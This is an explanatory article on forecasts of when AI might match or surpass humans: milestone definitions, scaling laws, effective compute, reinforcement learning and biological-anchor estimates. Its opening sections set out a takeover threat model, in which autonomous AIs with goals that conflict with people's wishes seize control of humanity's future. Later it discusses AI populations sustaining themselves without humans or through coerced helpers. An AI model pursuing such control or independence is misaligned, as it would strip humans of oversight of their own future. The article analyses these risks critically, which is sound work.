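# How soon could AI become a new intelligent species? Timelines, bottlenecks and the pace of scaling

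## What would count as a new intelligent species?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing software to running a company. There is no agreed test for it. Published forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to well past 2050, partly because forecasters use the term for different things. Some writers compare such an AI to a second intelligent species that would share the Earth with humans and might replace them as the most powerful species. The comparison explains why people care about the date, but it has to be made more specific before anyone can forecast it.

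### The second-species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, set the argument out in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans control the world more than any other species does, Ngo wrote, because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. AIs will eventually do better at the kinds of task on which that control rests. If those AIs do not want to obey, humanity drops to second place. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already named this the gorilla problem, after the apes whose future now depends on human choices. Ngo's version has four premises:

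1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. The goals will conflict with what people want.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future.

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gave reasons for each premise. Many training environments reward goal-directed behaviour, and goals learned there may later widen in scope. Human desires are complicated, and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are poor. Whether AIs would then take control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate politically. Ngo was most confident of the premise about intelligence and least confident of the one about large-scale goals, and conceded that the reasoning about goals might rely too much on treating machines like people.

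A forecast of AGI is relevant only to the premise about intelligence, and only partly, because Ngo meant AI far above the human level. Someone can expect AGI in 2028 and still think the rest of the argument is wrong.

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, reduced the argument to the premise that AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans, and the conclusion that this is scary. He called this "very far from airtight logic" but valued it as a way to prompt the right intuition.

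The logic has gaps. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a 2024 wiki page from a research group that also surveys AI researchers, lists three objections. One is that intelligence does not track dominance among animals in general. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it is hard to say in what sense they dominate moths. So the argument rests on the single case of humans. A defender can reply that intelligence leads to dominance only past some threshold, where language, tools and planning reinforce one another. That may be right, but nobody can check where the threshold lies because only one species is known to have crossed it.

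Another objection is that "cognitive ability" is too broad. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any human, but that doesn't enable it to dominate anyone. Anyone making the argument therefore has to specify which abilities matter, which forecasters in effect try to do when they choose milestones.

The remaining objection is that human power may owe less to individual brains than to culture, meaning people's habit of talking to one another and storing what they learn in books and tools. On this view, one very clever AI would not be very powerful. But AI systems can draw on the human written record too, and Ngo expected copying, cultural learning and self-improvement among many AGIs to matter a good deal on the way to superintelligence. If culture is the source of power, a population of AIs and how it is organised is more important than the ability of any single model, which makes the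 word "species" more apt.

### Ability, goals and survival

The word also covers properties that can exist separately. One is general ability, which is how well a system performs a wide range of tasks when someone assigns them. A system could have great general ability and no inclination to do anything in particular.

Goals that persist over time are separate from intelligence. Ngo observed that human success came from a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as from intelligence. Evolution gave animals behaviour that keeps them alive. AI developers might or might not train something similar into a machine, whether on purpose or by accident.

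Staying alive and multiplying doesn't require general ability, since bacteria do it with none. Today's AI models don't do it on their own, because people make the chips they run on and power, cool and repair the buildings that house them.

The biological comparison fails in other ways. Carlsmith pointed out that people choose how to design and train an AI. Animals need a generation to reproduce, while a model's owner can copy it like any other file, so a population of AIs can grow as fast as people can find chips to run it. AIs also have no counterpart to interbreeding or a lineage. Two copies of a model are more alike than twins, and its successor may be a new design. Natural selection worked without foresight, so the immense time it took is a poor guide to how long engineers will need. Ngo accepted that the two processes are not fully analogous but defended the comparison, arguing that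 humans are the best example of general intelligence anyone has.

Carlsmith also warned that AIs will, in a sense, be wearing human costumes, because developers train them to seem human-like. Fluent, friendly conversation is therefore weak evidence about what kind of thing is producing it.

### The milestones, roughly from easier to harder

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met that description. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, which measures AI abilities, disagreed because the model could not, for example, manage a profitable vending machine. But in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra also thought the debate was hardly worth having because the term is so loose. Several groups have tried to define it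 more precisely.

**Automated Coder**, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, is the lowest bar here. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) sets it at the point where the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The test doesn't cover deciding what to build, and human engineers might still be well worth their pay when an AI passes it. It is also hard to connect to measurements. The usual measure is a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, based on how long they take skilled humans. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

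**Superhuman AI Researcher** adds what the group calls research taste, meaning the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. An AI could meet this definition while being mediocre at law or medicine. Forecasters care about the milestone because it might change how fast everything after it happens.

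In a 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asked what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it vanished. Farm output would fall to zero, however many tractors there are. In her terms, AI reaches *adequacy* in a sector once output would stay above zero without people, *parity* when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess. Automated Coder and the current Superhuman AI Researcher are both parity tests, though the second compares AI with a stronger human team.

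An earlier definition was closer to supremacy. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) described a Superhuman AI Researcher as making all human researchers obsolete. Cotra thinks a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

**The LEAP panel's definition of AGI** extends beyond AI research to office work in general. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and proven forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the definition that panellists saw in April and May 2026. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running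 it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition of AGI leaves out all physical work and up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and those tasks could be the ones that keep a person in the job. It also excludes any model that a company keeps for internal use, however capable. Since a system could meet the definition while costing five times as much as a human, AGI would not necessarily put many people out of work at once.

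**Top-Expert-Dominating AI** matches or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work, a higher standard than matching very good professionals. Lifland and colleagues describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Cotra's version requires an AI to achieve ambitious long-term goals in any field better than that field's leading expert, at similar cost and speed, so one system would surpass Einstein at physics and Kissinger at statecraft. The standard still doesn't cover physical tasks. The AI Futures Project reserves "superintelligence" for a more capable AI, whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

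**High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** is the threshold used in the AI Impacts surveys. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) defined it for respondents as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as jury service for which being human is itself a qualification. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery. The question concerns feasibility, so HLMI could exist while most people still had jobs. A companion question about **full automation of labour** asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two events are logically close to the same, yet respondents placed full automation about 70 years later than HLMI.

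**Self-sufficient AI**, proposed by Cotra, is the only bar here that tests for survival. It means AI systems that, with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At a minimum, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. The AI population could grow for a while by making its own software more efficient. After that, it would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build more buildings and power stations. Later, it would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran short.

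Whether an AI meets this bar depends on deployment as well as ability. If people kept repairing the power stations themselves, an AI that could in principle have learnt the job might not have enough robots to do it once the people were gone. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, with a lag of no more than a couple of years, and any disagreement with her about that is important.

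In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. In her forecasts for the end of 2026, also in Planned Obsolescence, she gave it a 2.5% chance, Top-Expert-Dominating AI 5%, and near-full automation of AI research 10%. By near-full automation she meant that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace. She thought self-sufficient AI could arrive that soon mainly if AIs reached the harder cognitive milestones first. AIs at about the level of top experts would then work out how to run industry with the roughly ten thousand humanoid robots that manufacturers currently produce, or with other existing machinery.

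In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debated Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars for years. Lee's median estimate for when AI will no longer need humans was 50 years, mostly because of the physical work. They disagreed less about a weaker milestone, an AI population that directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought that could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. Cotra would like someone to track how many people the AI population needs. She guesses it needs tens of millions today. If the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers would be enough to keep the machines going.

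These bars are only loosely ranked. A Superhuman AI Researcher must match the best people in one field, while LEAP's AGI must be very good in hundreds of fields, so either could come first. A self-sufficient population might appear before machines beat people at every task, because it could be slower and more wasteful than human industry as long as it kept going. None of the bars requires a system to have goals of its own, though a population that maintained itself for centuries would have to pursue at least its own upkeep.

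Below, "AGI" means general ability at non-physical work, unless a source sets the bar elsewhere.

### How forecasters state a date

A timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. An informative one is a curve that shows, for each future year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, describes how analysts build such a curve from the AI Impacts surveys. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a smooth curve to these three points. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a lopsided curve that allows for a long tail of late dates. Analysts then average the respondents' curves, so the group's probability of arrival by 2040 is the mean of the individual probabilities for that year.

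The median, the number that appears in headlines, is the year at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of full coding automation by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The gap between his 50% and 90% dates is more than fifty years, compared with five years between his 10% and 50% dates. Lifland's best single guess was early, but he left plenty of room for the possibility that something would delay progress for decades.

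Many forecasts also carry a condition. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and *if that happens*, a median year of 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Quoted carelessly, this becomes "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the two figures gives a chance of about 40% by 2050, and the overall 50% point falls in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly.)

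Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". That assumption can no longer be taken for granted. On 1 December, AI Forecast Ledger recorded in *The Wire* (2026), its daily log of AI news, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement.

Forecasts based on trends also need a few units. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Multiplying 2.5 by 4.1 is one FLOP, and adding 3 to the result is another. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model until it performs well, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to do this. A thousand chips, each doing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a million seconds (about eleven and a half days).

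Small changes in doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, matter more than they seem to. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Over two years, a one-hour time horizon would grow to about 21 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours at the faster one.

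## Why does more computing power make AI more capable?

Training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since deep learning became the main approach in AI research, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (last updated October 2026). Models have become more capable as compute has grown. AI developers have spent heavily on enlarging models and training runs, which they call *scaling*, because they can calculate in advance how much additional compute will reduce a model's prediction error. It is harder to predict how much more capable a smaller error will make the model.

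### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. The text comes as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
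2. The training program checks which token really came next.
3. The program adjusts each parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made that token more probable.

After trillions of tokens the model has picked up spelling, grammar, facts and a good deal else, because all of these help with prediction.

The *loss* measures prediction error. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains it as average surprise. The surprise at each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. It is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. A loss of 2 means that the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14%.

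More compute makes it possible to train a bigger model, use more text, or both. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, as long as the other two weren't limiting the model. Each doubling of the parameters cut the loss by about 5%, and each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 11%. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent.

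This suggested that a company could make its AI more capable by spending more on computing power. But Kaplan and colleagues warned that the curve had to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built that floor into the formula. After training more than 400 models, they proposed:

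L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of compute removes. The term with N is the loss added because the model is too small to capture every pattern, and the term with D is the loss added because it is trained on a limited amount of text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

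The two teams disagreed about how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. They traced the difference to the way Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same number of tokens and used measurements from partway through as the results of shorter training. A run planned to be short would have reached a lower loss, so the method made training on small amounts of text look less effective than it was and made larger models look like the better use of compute.

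To test their recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on more than four times as much text. It predicted text better than Gopher and scored higher on most tests of ability.

### Ten times the compute, worked through

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a graph, by reading the colours of its dots, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its answer implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected fit agrees with 20:

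L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

Putting in the sizes of the two models, and then of two imaginary successors to Chinchilla with ten times its compute, gives these rounded figures:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
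| 10× compute, equal split | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 10× compute, mostly size | 385 billion | 2.5 trillion | 0.045 | 0.061 | 1.923 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 3%, because most of the loss is a fixed minimum of 1.817 that training can't reduce. The rest falls by about a third with each tenfold increase. In this formula, more compute always lowers the loss, but each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and produces a smaller absolute improvement.

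The split makes little difference over a single tenfold increase, as the last two rows show. But after three, a developer who had kept putting most of each increase into model size would be using more than twice the compute needed for the same loss.

These constants apply to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so they don't give the loss of a current model. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it isn't always the best ratio, because a company also has to pay to run the model. A smaller model costs less to run, as Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out, so training one on more text can be cheaper overall.

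### Effective compute

A better training method can improve a model as much as extra compute. According to the formula above, a model with Chinchilla's balance of size and training text could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute. *Effective compute* accounts for such gains by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms.

80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold every two years, or about threefold a year. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, rises about twelvefold. Over five years, training compute contributes a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 240, for a total of roughly 250,000. 80,000 Hours similarly projects that by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's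 leading model of 2023. The increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large.

The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. Elsewhere, the same article gives a growth rate of threefold a year for the total compute available for training and running AI, which would make the yearly gain ninefold rather than twelvefold. At that rate, reaching the factor of 250,000 would take about eight months longer, so the choice between the two rates makes little difference to a forecast of AGI. A lasting slowdown in both compute growth and algorithmic progress would matter much more. The calculation also assumes that an improved algorithm gives the same gain at every scale, which may not be true.

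Not all of the extra compute goes into pretraining any more. 80,000 Hours attributes the recent slowdown in pretraining growth to the arrival of better ways to spend the money. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also rejects the idea that pretraining no longer improves models, citing loss figures OpenAI published in November.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

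Before 2023, attempts to train models to reason mostly failed, because each step was too unreliable. A model that gets 90% of its steps right has only a 12% chance of completing twenty in a row. At 99% the chance is 82%. Once pretraining had produced models good enough to reach a correct answer some of the time, developers could train them on their own successes:

1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a piece of mathematics or code that must pass a test.
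2. The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, usually many times over.
3. The program checks the answers and adjusts the parameters so that the successful attempts become more likely.
4. The cycle repeats with new problems.

In autumn 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn a base model, GPT-4o, into o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that most non-specialists get wrong even with a search engine, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023. o1 scored 70%, about the same as people with doctorates in the relevant field. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced much of the result in January 2025, spending only about $1 million on compute for the reinforcement learning. Its model learned to backtrack from mistakes and weigh several hypotheses, though nobody had given it examples of either.

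The method also produces new training data. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 problems, keep the solutions that pass the check, and train the next model on them.

Reinforcement learning is limited by the base model, because if the model never solves a problem, there is no success to reinforce. It therefore still depends on pretraining. It is also limited by money. In 2024 reinforcement learning took a tiny share of training compute, so developers could increase it enormously by moving compute from other uses. 80,000 Hours reports that it now takes more than half. Moving all the remaining compute to it would less than double it, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

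The most important limit for AGI is that training requires a way to check the model's work. A computer can test a program in seconds, but a business strategy may take years to show results, and even then nobody can be sure the strategy caused them. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, since judging a plan is often easier than making one, but this gives a weaker training signal and costs more. Skills learned on mathematics might also carry over to other work. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin called the size of this spillover one of the main unknowns in forecasting. If it is large, more training on code and mathematics might be enough to reach human level at messy work too, whereas a small spillover would leave models superhuman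 at programming but mediocre at management.

### Longer reasoning when the model runs

The other new method uses compute after training. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps and reads them back, much as a person uses scrap paper, and longer reasoning tends to give better answers. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as the model reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal. A user can also run the same question many times and take the most common answer.

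AI models wrote more than 100 billion tokens to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. 80,000 Hours equates that with about a thousand years of human thought.

Training happens once, but reasoning uses compute every time a model answers a question. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. For a model of Chinchilla's size, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, and roughly 400 million such answers would use as much compute as training the model. 80,000 Hours suggests that spending 100,000 times more on a question might produce an answer that would otherwise be two years away.

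In January 2026 Wiblin argued that longer reasoning might account for more than half of 2025's gains, and that AI was on course to become uneconomical as a result. He took much of this back in July. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found that on the tasks METR uses to measure time horizons, a successful AI attempt still cost around 3% as much as a human one. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times more than a few years earlier, mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. This is one analysis of one set of mostly software tasks. If it holds more widely, a company could let a model reason about thirty times longer before it cost as much as a person. That would be a one-time gain, and the benefit would be less than thirtyfold because longer reasoning brings diminishing returns, as it does in people.

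Developers can turn some of this temporary gain into a permanent one. They let a model reason at length, train a new model to produce the same answers immediately, and then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at the board game Go in a similar way. The process works best when the answers can be checked, as in Go, where clear rules determine the winner.

### The Mythos jump

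Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in 2026, is the most discussed recent case of what a bigger model might add. Anthropic tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. Its models' scores had risen steadily for two years, and then Mythos gained about six months' worth of progress in three months. If that pace had continued, AGI would arrive in half the time.

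Wiblin and 80,000 Hours both favour a less dramatic explanation. Anthropic seems to have pretrained a new model from scratch, larger than any before it, and so gained the benefits of scale earlier than the trend suggested. Mythos is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's previous Opus models. If the company increased the training text in proportion, the run would have needed about 25 times the compute. In the two months after Mythos, progress returned to roughly its old rate, even though Anthropic's staff were using the model in their research. If this explanation is right, the jump brought AGI forward by about three months, and similar jumps will follow every year or two as companies gather enough chips for another record-sized run.

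The explanation is consistent with scaling laws, but there is little evidence for it. Outsiders don't know how big the model is, and Wiblin stressed that the return to trend was based on "only two data points".

METR published an assessment in November that drew on Anthropic's internal models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, replotted METR's graph and concluded that a jump alone doesn't fit the later data, but that a jump followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before fits quite well. On the same forum, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspected that Anthropic's faster pace had a different cause, and that the company might simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's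 did the same in late 2025.

These accounts can all be partly right, since one concerns a single jump in capability and the others concern the rate of progress before and after it. A larger pretraining run probably explains much of the jump, but it does not explain all of Anthropic's acceleration well.

### Does ability follow loss?

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rather than the abilities people want from AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the fullest recent case that lower loss leads to greater ability. He argued that intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that most other techniques only harness it. On this view, predicting text well eventually requires understanding whatever produced it. For example, a model can guess the style of a worked calculation from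 surface patterns, but it can't reliably predict the answer without doing the arithmetic.

Chinchilla supports this. It was trained with the same compute as Gopher but had a lower loss, and it scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four. It was also trained on far more text, so some of the gain may come from knowledge alone. OpenAI's models show the same pattern. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while groundbreaking results in mathematics began at about 0.76.

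But that last threshold became known only afterwards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The formula can't predict this because loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are routine. The same 0.05 improvement might come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a new ability to do algebra.

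Loss also leaves out gains from the two newer routes, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. In December, Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning doesn't lower it either. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from training after pretraining and from reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

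Vladimir Ivanov, of the AI research group Aether, tried to measure how much models can improve without a lower loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, he took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model. He then fitted a line that predicted each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. For comparison, Epoch AI gives a score of 147 to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 155 to GPT-5.2 Pro, released that December.

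The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%) didn't require a lower loss. Changing the test text from code to web pages made little difference. But the sample is small, and the release date reflects everything that improved over those 18 months, so the result can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Ivanov doubted that the figure would apply to the leading companies' closed models.

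*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but broad indices of ability show no matching acceleration. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much use they make of extra output tokens, so the same gain in prediction need not show up equally in every test.

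A company can therefore forecast the loss of its next model fairly well before paying to train it, but no formula converts that loss into a date for AGI. 80,000 Hours instead compares compute directly with test scores. Scores on a varied set of difficult questions rose steadily as training compute grew a thousandfold, and an OpenAI coding model solved progressively harder problems over a 100,000-fold increase. This comparison is closer to what people want to know, but it works only for abilities that someone has found a way to test.

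## Can the date be worked out from the human brain or from past technologies?

Some forecasters have estimated how much computation it took to produce the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. AGI might arrive once companies can afford about that much. Another approach, which doesn't depend on how minds work, is to estimate how often people achieve technological goals this ambitious after a given number of years of trying.

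### What did the brain cost to train?

The best-known attempt to work out the date from the human brain is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI stands for transformative AI. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, which is close to AGI.

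Cotra began with the brain's speed, which Carlsmith had estimated for the same foundation. A brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one FLOP, which gives up to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long guide to Cotra's report, gives Carlsmith's full range as 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, so this starting figure could be a hundred times too high or too low.

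The simplest way to get a training budget from it is to treat growing up as the training run. A person takes about 32 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, to become fully productive:

10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Cotra called this the lifetime anchor and gave it little credence. The figure is only ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, for about $1 million. If that much compute were enough for AGI, some company would probably have built it already. Machines also learn from far more experience than people do (AlphaStar practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes), and babies may be born with a feel for faces, objects and language. Cotra therefore multiplied the figure by a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words. After ruling out amounts of compute that developers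 had already tried, she arrived at a median of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Google has since exceeded the unadjusted figure with PaLM, a 2022 language model that was nowhere near AGI. Epoch AI puts PaLM's training at 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

If babies inherit a head start, perhaps the budget should include what it cost evolution to give them one. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10<sup>16</sup> seconds. Most of those animals were tiny, so Cotra let nematode worms stand in for all of them. She assumed 10<sup>21</sup> worms alive at any moment, each doing 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second:

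10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds = 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP

This evolution anchor is 10<sup>17</sup> times the lifetime figure, although both are estimates of what it took to train a human brain.

Cotra thought 10<sup>41</sup> was probably more than enough. Engineers can avoid a lot of evolution's waste. AlphaStar, for example, learned to play StarCraft with less computation than the world's animals perform in one second, which is far too little time for evolution to produce an animal that could play the game. But the true requirement could be higher. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) objects that the figure counts only the animals' brains. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, which could add many orders of magnitude.

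Cotra put most of her weight on a third approach, which takes only the brain's speed from biology and everything else from machine learning:

1. A model as capable as a brain needs about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second. This is ten times the brain's own figure, because engineered devices tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.
2. A neural network of the usual design that does this much work has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
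3. By the scaling laws of 2020, a network of that size needs something like 10<sup>14</sup> training examples.
4. Each example lasts as long as it takes to find out whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra called this the effective horizon length.

The training compute is the speed times the horizon times the number of examples. For a horizon of about nine hours (32,000 seconds), it comes to 10<sup>16</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP.

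The horizon here is how long a model waits for feedback during training, which is different from METR's time horizon. Feedback on a guessed word is immediate, but a model learning to run companies might wait years for it. Cotra considered horizons from a second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. The compute needed rises ten-million-fold from her short case to her long one.

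She added one more anchor, in which the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. She herself objected that mice have a genome of about the same size. If genome-sized models were feasible, researchers could have spent about $2 million to train one that learnt new games as a mouse-sized brain would, and nobody had managed anything similar.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
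|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to years | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

### When could anyone afford it?

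These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To get a date, Cotra projected three trends: how fast better algorithms would cut the compute needed, how fast compute would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend. For the nine-hour horizon, which she thought likeliest, her middle assumptions work out roughly like this:

- **Algorithms.** The requirement halves every two years, but can fall by no more than a factor of a thousand. It therefore drops from 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP in 2020 to 3 × 10<sup>31</sup> around 2040 and stays there.
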